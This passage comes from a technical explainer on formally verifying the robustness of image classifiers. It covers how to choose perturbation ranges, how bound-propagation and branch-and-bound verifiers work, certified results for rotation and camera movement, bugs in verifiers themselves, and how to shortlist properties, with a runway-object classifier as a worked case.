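| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the paper's running text gives 0.80 and 0.86.) People tolerate far larger changes than the usual norm balls allow. None of the 13 classifiers met the resulting requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. ResNet50's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point under noise that people tolerate.

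*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 14 transformations, 16 classes and 7,718 participants. Some transformations, such as different kinds of noise, affected people in much the same way, so one experiment could set the limit for several of them.

These thresholds depend on how the researchers run the experiment. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that images designed to fool networks also increase the error rate of people who see them only briefly. People with more time might therefore tolerate larger changes. Testing more participants would probably lower the thresholds, since a larger sample can detect a smaller drop in accuracy. The task also matters, because telling a car from a truck takes more detail than telling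 a car from a tree.

A verifier can't use the thresholds directly either. They describe average performance, so some pictures within the limit may be illegible, while a proof covers every picture in the range. Someone also has to convert Δv into a range of brightness or contrast for each picture. As Shen and colleagues point out, the underlying formula doesn't work for geometric changes, so this method can't be used to decide how far a 6 may be rotated.

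### Borrowing a conventional radius

Most robustness research takes its radius from earlier research. The best-known value is 8/255, about 3% of the range of a colour value. The original aim was to keep changes too small to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used 0.007 in a demonstration on one network because that was the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network converted the pixel values. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) described the radius as "a hyper-parameter to be chosen", a setting left to the researcher. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and both remain common. It also gave an upper limit, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

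*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that a search for a rigorous justification of the similar radius 0.03 found none. The usual explanation, that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball, does not single out 0.03, because if it holds for 0.03 it also holds for every smaller radius.

Some verification papers choose the size of the change in ways that are sensible for comparing verifiers but unrelated to what a camera will encounter. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes some of its radii from ranges common in earlier verification work. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) adjusts the radius until the problem becomes hard for the solver. *FocusBranch* (2026) covers changes to between three and six pixels for most networks, but only three for the two most difficult ones, as earlier studies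 did.

A shared radius makes published results comparable. But a network that beats another at one radius may lose to it at a different one, so a curve of accuracy against radius is more informative than accuracy at a single radius.

How visible a change of a given size is also depends on the image. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, describe changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with the 727 images that Bartoldson and colleagues found. A likely reason is that attacks on very robust networks mislead people more often. In a survey about larger photographs of birds, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image. For biomedical images, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical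 images* (2026) mainly used 4/255.

Someone choosing a radius for a product can start with 8/255 to compare their network with published ones. But it is a poor final choice unless they can connect it to the sensor's noise or an attacker's abilities, and real attackers don't have to stay within it.

### One range does not fit every image

Suppose a classifier must identify the brighter half of an image. One image has a left half of brightness 0.9 and a right half of 0.1, while another has 0.55 and 0.45. At radius 0.1, the left half of the first image always stays brighter, but in the second image the right half can become brighter, and a correct classifier must then change its answer. A radius of 0.04 would suit the second image but would leave most of the safe changes to the first unchecked. Addepalli and colleagues report that an image's contrast is related to whether a change of a given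 size can alter the class a person assigns to it.

The amount of change the answer must survive also differs between classes. A round 0 still looks like a 0 at any angle, but a 6 turned far enough looks like a 9. A single rotation limit for all ten digits would have to suit the 6, so it would cover only a small part of the rotations the network should tolerate for the 0.

Setting a separate limit for each class is practical if an expert can simply state the limits, as with rotated digits. It takes more work if finding them requires experiments. For each transformation, Hu and colleagues collected 5,000 judgments of whether an altered picture showed a car. Repeating this for ten classes and eight transformations would take 400,000 judgments.

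Setting a separate limit for each image takes even more work. If five people each judge five versions of a picture to locate its limit, then 10,000 test images and eight transformations require two million judgments. A norm ball would require more than this, because people would have to find the most misleading picture in the ball before judging it. Tramèr and colleagues' program took minutes per digit, and at radius 0.4 it succeeded much less often than the researcher who edited digits by hand.

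A computer can find a separate limit for each image automatically. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual method, which runs a verifier repeatedly to narrow down the largest radius at which the network keeps its answer. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the search began with 20 radii for each pair of image and network and continued in finer steps, with a one-hour timeout per attempt. Many attempts near the boundary ran out of time.

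This search measures how large a change the network tolerates, which may be more or less than it should. If a team copies the result into its specification, the network will pass by construction. The measured radius is useful when compared with a limit from another source. If the network keeps its answer well beyond the point where people change theirs, it is over-invariant, and a larger radius would be a worse result.

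Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the requirement for each image in a large ball should depend on what people see in it. If people still give the original label, the network should too. If they give a different label, the network should change its answer to match, and if they can't assign a label, there is no requirement. A ball mixes all three kinds of image, but rotation separates them into ranges of angle. A specification for a particular 6 could require the answer "6" up to 30 degrees either way and "9" between 150 and 210 degrees, with no requirement in between. Someone would still have to look at that 6 to set the exact limits, but could leave a wide margin. The second requirement also catches a network that answers "6" at every angle, which no local robustness property around the upright digit would do.

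## What each property costs to check

Once a property has a formula and a range, a verifier can attempt the proof. The attempt may take a fraction of a second or never finish. At one minute per image, checking one property for the 10,000 test images of MNIST takes one machine about a week, and checking twenty takes more than four months. The time depends on the network, the kind of change and the width of the range, so a team should know roughly how verifiers work before it decides how many candidate properties to check.

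### Bounding the scores

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of any method. It starts with a lowest and highest value for each pixel and computes a range for every number in each successive layer, up to the final scores. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it applies the function to both ends of the range.

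For the four-pixel network and the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1, the interval method bounds the score between −0.8 and 1.2. These bounds are exact because the network has only one layer and the pixels vary independently. A uniform brightness shift of up to 0.1 gives each pixel the same range, so the method returns the same bounds. The true score stays at 0.2 under any such shift, but the bounds are loose because the intervals include no information about the pixels changing together.

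Interval bounds lose information in this way in deeper networks, even for norm balls. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the results. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer.

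Linear bounds avoid much of the loss. The CROWN method bounds each score by formulas in the original inputs and replaces the inputs with numbers only at the end. In the brightness example, the formula is 0.2 + 3b − 3b + 2b − 2b, so b cancels and the bound is exactly 0.2.

The difficulty is relu, whose graph has a bend. If its input x may lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, CROWN encloses the graph between two straight lines:

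λx ≤ relu(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1

Suppose a network has one input t between −1 and 1, and its score is 1.1 − relu(t) − relu(−t). Interval bounds allow both relu terms to equal 1 at once, which gives a lowest score of −0.9. Linear bounds limit the terms to at most (t + 1)/2 and (1 − t)/2, which always add up to 1, so they give a lowest score of 0.1. This is the true minimum, and it proves that the score is always positive.

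Straight-line bounds can also be too loose. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds some of its test networks from differences of the form relu(s + b) − relu(s + c), where b is larger than c. Such a difference is never negative, but if s lies between −1 and 1, b is 0.1 and c is −0.1, bounding the two terms separately gives a lower bound of about −0.4. A verifier that relied on this bound might have to answer "unknown" about a true property.

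### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can use *branch and bound*, which means splitting the problem into parts and computing bounds for each. In the example with t, it could split the inputs at 0. If t is at least 0, relu(−t) is 0 and relu(t) is at most 1, so even interval bounds give a lowest score of 0.1. The same holds for negative t. The two cases cover every input, which proves the property.

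A verifier can split the range of an input or split on whether the input to a particular ReLU is positive. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, as with the five inputs of an aircraft network or the single angle of a rotation. It is infeasible for a norm ball around an MNIST digit, because halving the range of every pixel once creates 2^784 parts. For larger image networks, verifiers therefore usually split on ReLUs. Each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so 300 of them allow up to 2^300, or about 10^90. Good bounds make the search feasible by settling most branches early. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also bounds thousands of cases at once on a GPU.

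Branch and bound on a ReLU network is complete, meaning that with unlimited time and exact arithmetic it always ends in a proof or a counterexample. There is no known way to guarantee that it finishes quickly.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a relu network has a counterexample is NP-complete. One part of this is that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, by running the network on it. The other is that many notoriously hard puzzles can be rewritten as verification problems. They used 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute one such condition as:

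1 − relu(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Another layer adds these results. The property "the total is always less than the number of conditions" is false exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The full construction needs extra units to handle inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

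The theorem concerns the worst case, so a team can't use it to predict how long its own properties will take to check. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on two older sets of robustness problems, with six minutes per problem on a 32-core server. On 90 problems about fully connected MNIST networks, PyRAT did best, with 47 correct answers. On 30 problems about small convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, Marabou solved 20 and PyRAT only 8. A team that tries only one verifier may conclude that a property takes too long to check when another verifier would prove it.

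False properties are often faster to check than true ones, because an attack may find a counterexample in seconds. Many verifiers run an attack before attempting a proof.

Some of the difficulty is also predictable. Troxell and colleagues sample inputs from the perturbation set to estimate how close the network comes to changing its answer, how many ReLUs are undecided, and how many input directions the score is sensitive to. On seven of the convolutional problems, at least three of the five verifiers failed, and all seven problems had more than 1,000 sensitive directions. No MNIST problem had even half that many. Estimates like these could help a team set aside hopeless candidates before spending days on them.

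### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on networks of almost any size and design, but it doesn't provide certainty. It builds a new classifier from the original network. To classify an image, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the noise on each pixel follows a bell curve of width σ, and the original network answers "7" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then the smoothed classifier provably answers "7" for every image within an l2 distance of

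σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The reason is that a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one.

Nobody can try every noisy copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample. If the network answers "7" on all of 1,000 copies, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, that bound gives a certified radius of about 0.62. If the network answered "7" on all of 10,000 copies, the radius would rise to only 0.80.

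The guarantee can fail, though at this confidence level it should fail for at most one image in a thousand on average. It covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so the product must run the network many times for every image. It also suits l2 balls much better than l-infinity balls. On an MNIST digit, the largest l-infinity ball that fits inside an l2 ball of radius 0.62 has a radius of only 0.022.

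Researchers have adapted the idea to rotations and other transformations by randomizing the transformation's parameter instead of the pixels. Cohen and colleagues need a deterministic guarantee, so they reject such methods.

Here is roughly what each method can do:

| Method | Possible result | Properties it suits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Proof or "unknown" | Small norm balls, mostly on networks trained for this method | Ignores all connections between pixels |
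| Linear bounds | Proof or "unknown" | Norm balls, brightness, contrast, fixed filters, narrow ranges of rotation | Loosen with depth and with wide ranges |
| Branch and bound | Proof or counterexample, if it finishes | The same, plus limits on output values and comparisons between two inputs | Time can grow exponentially |
| Randomized smoothing | Stable answer with high probability | l2 balls, and transformations with few parameters | Applies only to the smoothed classifier |

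Comparisons between two inputs appeared in the 2026 verification competition, which included 50 monotonicity problems about the aircraft networks.

### What the 2026 competition attempted

Thirteen tools entered that competition, which had 3,618 problems about 553 networks. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024. Vibecheck came second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck was new, and Ladner and colleagues report that its two developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool from Anthropic.

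The problems give an idea of the sizes involved. The last column is an average, calculated from each benchmark's total time budget:

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Inputs that vary | Problems | Time allowed per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 8 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
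| Generated road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 minutes |
| VGGNet16 photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

VGGNet16 was the largest network entered, but entry shows only that a proof was requested, not that one was completed. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a completed proof on one of the CIFAR-100 networks, and Troxell and colleagues say current verifiers can handle millions of parameters. The number of parameters alone is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The networks for generated images have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, so a verifier can split their ranges into smaller parts.

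Memory is another limit. Computing linear bounds requires storing large tables of coefficients as well as the network's weights, and standard tools keep all of this on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work for one very wide layer between two GPUs, which cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, the same technique had to use intervals for some intermediate steps. On a six-layer network, this moved the bounds by up to 792. The bounds were still correct, but they were probably too loose to prove anything.

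### Rotation, one slice at a time

Rotation has only one parameter, but each pixel follows a curve as the angle changes, while the bounding methods need straight lines. A tool called DeepG finds these lines, and Cohen and colleagues explain how. For each pixel and each small range of angles, it looks for numbers A and B such that:

A·θ + B ≤ pixel value at angle θ, for every θ in the range

A second line bounds the pixel from above in the same way. DeepG finds the lower line in three steps:

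1. It rotates the image by a number of sampled angles and picks the line that stays below all the sampled pixel values while lying as close to them as possible on average. The curve may still dip below this line between two samples.
2. It calculates a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change as the angle changes.
3. It cuts the range into smaller pieces and measures the gap in the middle of each. Within a piece, the gap can shrink by at most L times half the piece's width. DeepG shifts the line by enough to allow for the worst case.

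For instance, suppose the range is 1 degree wide, L is 0.3 per degree and there are ten pieces. Every angle is within 0.05 degrees of the middle of its piece, so the gap can shrink by at most 0.015. If the smallest measured gap is 0.002, lowering the line by 0.013 makes it valid everywhere. With a hundred pieces, the gap can shrink by at most 0.0015, so the line moves down by at most 0.0015 more than necessary.

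A straight line fits a curve better over a short stretch, so the tools also divide the full range of angles into slices and verify the network on each one. The image counts as verified only if verification succeeds on every slice.

DeepG solves an optimization problem for every pixel and then refines pieces of the range one after another, which is slow. Cohen and colleagues' replacement, Super-DeepG, uses the fact that the best line must touch at least one sampled point, because otherwise it could move closer to all of them. This leaves a short list of candidates to calculate directly. Super-DeepG also cuts the range into equal pieces from the start, so a GPU can process all the pixels and pieces in parallel.

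They tested both tools on 100 images from each collection. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and rotation | Slice | Correct without rotation | Certified | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° either way | 1° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° either way | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
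| TinyImageNet, up to 5° either way | 0.02° | 59% | 18% | Did not scale | 3.73 |

At these speeds, checking all 10,000 MNIST test images would take just over an hour with Super-DeepG and 24 days with DeepG. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since Super-DeepG ran on a GPU, while DeepG can't use one and ran on a 20-core processor. The 526-fold speedup is therefore not due to better mathematics alone, but a team with a GPU would still benefit from it.

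Narrower slices take longer to check but certify more images. With slices of 6 degrees, Super-DeepG needed as little as 0.13 seconds per MNIST image but certified only 86%. Narrower slices don't help, however, when the bounds are too crude. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) introduced a fast interval method for rotation, and Cohen and colleagues ran it on the same CIFAR-10 network. It certified 23% of images at 44 seconds per image, and with slices ten times narrower it took 443 seconds per image and certified no more.

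On an MNIST network trained to suit it, the same interval method certified 94.2% of the digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, taking 0.002 seconds per digit. A team that can still retrain its network may reduce verification time more by doing so than by buying hardware.

### Moving the camera

When a car approaches a stop sign from the side, the sign's image changes more through perspective than through rotation in the picture plane. For a flat object, this change is a *homography*, a transformation that keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel ones converge. Its formula divides by the depth of each point, so the pixel values follow more complicated curves than under rotation.

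Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the approach of sampled lines and Lipschitz corrections to such changes, using up to two line segments per bound. They then tried to certify competition networks on 100 images from each of three collections:

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
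| Roll (tilting sideways), up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down), up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right), up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Shift along the x axis, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Shift along the y axis, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Shift along the z axis, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the 600 traffic-sign problems. For the rest, it looked for failures among all pictures that fit between the pixel bounds, including some that no camera position could produce. The zeros for traffic signs therefore do not mean that a small camera movement makes the network misread every sign. Still, these networks were already known to be fragile under ordinary norm-ball changes, and filling the picture's empty borders more realistically did not help. On a laptop, verification took about an hour and a half on average for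 traffic signs, compared with 8 seconds for MNIST.

The certified share falls quickly as the range widens. For yaw on MNIST, it was 76% at 1 degree, 25% at 5 and zero at 10. Dividing the range into slices would probably have helped, but Durand and colleagues did not do so here. They also tested a network that detects whether the runway is visible, as an aid to pilots, and that had not been trained for robustness. They certified 16% of its test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

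The method assumes a flat scene with nothing in front of it. It suits road signs and runways, but not pedestrians.

### Combining transformations

Separate proofs don't cover a sign that is rotated, shifted and dim at once, and joint proofs multiply the number of cases to verify. In their MNIST experiments, Cohen and colleagues split rotation into 60 slices of 1 degree. They split translation by up to one pixel in each direction into steps of 0.2 pixels, which makes a 10 by 10 grid. Verifying the two properties separately means checking 60 + 100 = 160 pieces, while verifying every combination means checking 60 × 100 = 6,000.

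They did not report a joint run, but its time can be roughly estimated from their timings. Translation took 1.34 seconds per image, or 0.0134 seconds per cell. At that rate, a joint run with 6,000 cells would take about 80 seconds per image, or more than nine days for the 10,000 test images. Checking the two properties separately would take less than five hours.

The true figure could be much higher, because the Lipschitz correction also takes more computation. Super-DeepG cuts each parameter's range into N pieces. With N = 250, as in the MNIST rotation run, one parameter needs 250 measurements per pixel in each slice, but three parameters need 250³, or more than 15 million. Coarser pieces would reduce the number but loosen the bounds.

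Some extra transformations don't multiply the work like this. A brightness shift b changes each pixel by exactly b unless the pixel value clips, so the straight lines remain just as accurate and b may not need slices of its own. The perturbation set still grows, which makes the proof about the network harder. A team could reasonably try rotation with brightness before rotation with translation.

Objects that move separately add parameters as well. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) used DeepG on simulated scenes, giving each object its own transformation. Bounding the pixels of a 100 by 100 image took 4.3 seconds for a single pendulum and 26.2 seconds for a two-joint arm, not including the time to verify the network.

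### Errors in the proof itself

Rounding is one reason a completed proof can still be wrong. Common 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so near a score of 10 the computer can't represent differences smaller than about 0.000001. If the correct class wins by less than that, the verifier's conclusion may depend on the order in which it adds numbers. PyRAT allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but many verifiers don't. A simple precaution is to strengthen the postcondition, for example by requiring the correct class to win by at least 0.001.

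Programming mistakes are another cause, and they are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most verification problems. Troxell and colleagues therefore created VeriStress-GT, a collection of problems whose answers follow from the way they built the networks. In one design, the first layers compute

t + relu(α − x) + relu(x − β)

for each input x. Between α and β both relu terms are zero, so every input in that range produces the same number t. However complicated the remaining layers are, the network's answer can't change there.

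All 225 problems in the main test were robust, yet several verifiers reported some of them as not robust, mainly because of numerical tolerance. For example, some verifiers failed when the radius was 0.999 times the largest one at which the network was robust. These false alarms waste time, but they don't result in a non-robust network being certified.

In a separate test on networks known *not* to be robust, one popular verifier "proved" false properties because it mishandled output conditions joined by "or". Robustness files normally contain such a condition, since a counterexample to "this is a 7" is an image that scores higher as a 0, or as a 1, and so on, than as a 7. The developers have since fixed the bug.

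The annual competition catches only some of these errors. Troxell and colleagues, citing the 2025 edition, write that a majority vote settles disagreements caused by numerical tolerance. A vote is weak evidence when several tools share code or make the same approximation. The 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues set out rely on the counterexample instead of a vote. But if the counterexample breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it receives full points and tools that claimed a proof lose none, so two contradictory answers can both count.

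A claimed proof goes unchallenged unless some tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, returns "proved" when its search of sampled inputs suggests that no violation exists, and its developer describes those answers as unsound. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but few people can check a proof with millions of cases by hand. For the most important properties, it is worth running a second verifier that shares as little code as possible with the first.

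## Choosing the shortlist and what it gives up

A team with twenty candidate properties, each with a formula and a range, can rarely afford to prove them all. Starting with the cheapest is tempting, but a cheap proof may concern a change that never happens, or one that another proof already covers. Five questions help decide which candidates to keep:

- How bad would a violation be?
- How likely is the change in use?
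- Can anyone write the change as a formula?
- How much would the proof cost?
- Does another property on the list already imply this one?

For the road-sign reader, the answers to the first four might look like this:

| Change to a stop sign's picture | Harm if the network fails | How likely | Formula | Cost of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | Car drives through the junction | Every evening | Multiply all pixels by one factor | Low |
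| Oblique view | Same | Every approach | Change of perspective | Very high |
| Dirt on the lens | Same | Common in winter | A patch at any position | Moderate to high |
| Sticker on the sign | Same | Depends on attackers | Any pattern in a small patch | High |
| Every pixel changes separately | Hard to describe | Requires access to the camera signal | Norm ball | Moderate to high |

A candidate property may be impractical to prove because it is hard to write as a formula or needs too much computation, but whether it matters still depends on how harmful a failure would be and how likely the conditions are. The viewing angle changes every time a vehicle approaches a traffic sign, yet Durand and colleagues could not certify a single sign against the camera movements they tried. A team in that position should retrain the network or hand the property to its testers rather than drop it from the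 list of candidates.

When an attacker can pick whichever change works, it is more useful to judge a change's likelihood by how hard it is to carry out than by how often it has happened. For example, far more people can put a sticker on a sign than can tamper with the camera signal.

### When one property implies another

Suppose the property (X, Y) means that the network's output lies in Y for every input in X. Then:

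if X₁ ⊆ X₂ and Y₂ ⊆ Y₁, then (X₂, Y₂) implies (X₁, Y₁)

A property therefore implies another if it covers at least the same inputs and is at least as strict about the output. The sticker property in the earlier list does not imply the dirt property, even though a spot of dirt is one of the patterns that could fill a small patch. The sticker property only forbids the network to report a speed limit, while the dirt property requires it to report a sign at which the car must stop. A network that reported no sign at all would satisfy the sticker property and violate the dirt property. The team could drop the dirt property if it gave the sticker property the stricter output condition and let the patch lie anywhere in the picture, provided the spots are no larger than the patch.

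The l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.1, so a proof for the ball makes a separate brightness proof unnecessary. But that proof may fail because of other images in the ball, as it does for the four-pixel network. A team that checked only the ball would not learn that this network is robust to brightness shifts of up to 0.1.

Norm balls are not useful for verifying robustness to rotations and camera movements. Estornell and colleagues point out that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, so pixel bounds wide enough to include it would be "vacuously loose". *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that none of the CIFAR-10 test images stayed within the usual norm balls after being scaled, rotated and shifted. Enlarging the balls doesn't help, because at radius 0.5 they all contain the same grey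 image, so a network can't label everything in one ball a cat and everything in another a dog.

Some verifiers use containment to save work, and they face the same trade-off. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that check many related properties of one image, such as properties that each let a different handful of pixels change. The tool stores a region of values from part-way through the network for which it has already proved the answer. If the values for a later property fall inside that region, the proof is complete. A wider region would contain more properties, but it also leaves more ReLUs undecided, and the bounds can become too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues' own tool, which predicts where stored regions will save time, was on average only 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method of this kind.

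### A shortlist for taxiing aircraft

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024) provides a real example of a shortlist. A team from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus verified a prototype network meant to help pilots spot objects while taxiing. The team cropped greyscale images centred on an object from video that Airbus had collected on 400 flights over two years, then reduced them to 32 by 32 pixels. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and sorts the images into aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative" (no object). It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. Airbus does not plan to use this version in a product.

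The shortlist had three kinds of change: noise, brightness and contrast. Elboher and colleagues describe them as common and relevant to vision. Brightness and contrast depend on conditions such as weather and time of day, which are hard to predict outdoors. Noise comes partly from the camera's sensor and electronics, where engineers can reduce it. All three also suit existing verifiers, which probably influenced the choice.

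Noise was an l-infinity ball of radius ε. For brightness, the team put an extra layer in front of the network, with an additional input b that the layer adds to every pixel. If the pixels are fixed and b varies between −β and β, the verifier checks brightness alone. If the pixels can also vary by up to ε, it checks brightness and noise together. For contrast, the extra layer has a single input c and computes

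x′ = μ + c·(x − μ)

where c lies between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, and μ is fixed at 0.2585. Because c multiplies the pixels, they can't vary at the same time without breaking the linear arithmetic that most verifiers need. The team therefore had to build a separate network for each picture and could not combine contrast with noise.

They wanted results for five levels of noise and six of brightness, or 30 combinations per picture, and allowed more than six hours for each attempt. Many of these attempts were unnecessary because the properties imply one another. A counterexample at one setting is also a counterexample at every larger setting, and a proof at one setting covers every smaller one. Their search starts with the most noise and no brightness change, and then follows two rules:

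1. After a counterexample, go to the next lower noise level, because adding brightness changes at the current level would fail too.
2. After a proof, go to the next brightness level, because less noise at the current level would pass too.

The search follows the boundary between proofs and counterexamples in a staircase pattern. If no attempt times out, it needs at most ten steps instead of 30. Some did time out, so the average was about 12. The team still got 59% of the results without running the verifier. By comparison, a binary search over nine levels saved 62% of the runs.

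Here are some of the results, in numbers of pictures:

| Change | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise up to 0.05 with brightness up to 0.1 | 194 | 371 | 532 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
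| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

(The contrast rows cover all 1,145 correctly classified pictures. The others cover 1,097, because the analysis of 48 pictures ran out of time.)

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. At a noise radius of 0.1, the network could not have been more robust to noise than to the other two changes, because the noise ball contains every brightness shift of up to 0.1 and every contrast change with γ = 0.1, which moves no pixel by more than 0.074. The size of the gap is the informative part. If the team had dropped the brightness property because the noise property implies it, they would have proved brightness robustness for 14 pictures instead of 1,073.

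The team found the result somewhat reassuring, since outdoor light is hard to predict and engineers can reduce some of the noise. But an l-infinity ball is a poor model of sensor noise. Random noise is very unlikely to produce the worst pattern in the ball, and a faulty pixel that turns white can be far outside it. The brightness formula also doesn't clip pixel values, so even the proofs for shifts of 0.5 don't cover a washed-out picture in which many pixels have reached pure white.

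The shortlist excluded rotation, blur, rain and dirt on the lens. It also excluded small shifts, although each test picture was centred on its object and a system in a moving aircraft may not centre objects as precisely. The team left simultaneous changes of brightness and contrast for future work.

The postcondition also treats every mistake alike, so calling a vehicle an aircraft counts as much as overlooking a person. To account for how bad a violation would be, we could add another property for pictures of people that only forbids the answer "negative". The existing properties imply this one, so it would hold at least as often, and a failure would be much more alarming.

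### Properties compete during training

If a team adds a property to the list and the network fails it, the team will usually retrain the network, and training it to satisfy one property can make it worse at another.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable in a simple model. Their result involves the l1 ball, which limits the total change across all inputs. In an illustration with numbers chosen to fit their formulas, the class is +1 or −1, and each example has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the class. Each weak feature is random, with an average of 0.02 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature reveals almost nothing about the class, but the sum of all the weak features averages 200 times the class with a standard deviation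 of 100, so its sign matches the class about 98% of the time.

An l-infinity change of 0.04 can move each weak feature's average from 0.02 to −0.02, which reverses the weak features' evidence, but it barely affects the strong feature. An l1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it moves the sum of the weak features by at most 2. So a classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands the l-infinity change, and one that relies on the weak features withstands the l1 change.

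No classifier can withstand both the l-infinity change and the l1 change. When the l-infinity change reverses the weak features of a class +1 example, its strong feature is still usually +1, and its weak features now average −0.02. When the l1 change flips the strong feature of a class −1 example, the result looks the same, so any answer is wrong for one of the two. A classifier's error rate, averaged over the two kinds of change, is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1. A similar theorem covers l-infinity noise together with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

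Real images are less tidy than this, so Tramèr and Boneh also measured the conflict. They trained networks on the more damaging of two kinds of change for each image, then attacked them:

| Images and changes | Best possible without a conflict | Either change | A mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 noise | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| MNIST, l-infinity noise and rotation with shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |

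The "best possible" figure is the lower of the two scores from networks that each specialise in one kind of change. The last column shows results for mixtures of the changes at reduced strength, for example half the noise with half the rotation. On MNIST, such mixtures did far more damage than either change at full strength, so a shortlist with separate properties for noise and rotation would miss many of these failures. Training also takes more computation, in proportion to the number of kinds of change.

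Specialising was much worse, however. An MNIST network trained only against l-infinity noise withstood both noise and rotation on just 0.2% of digits.

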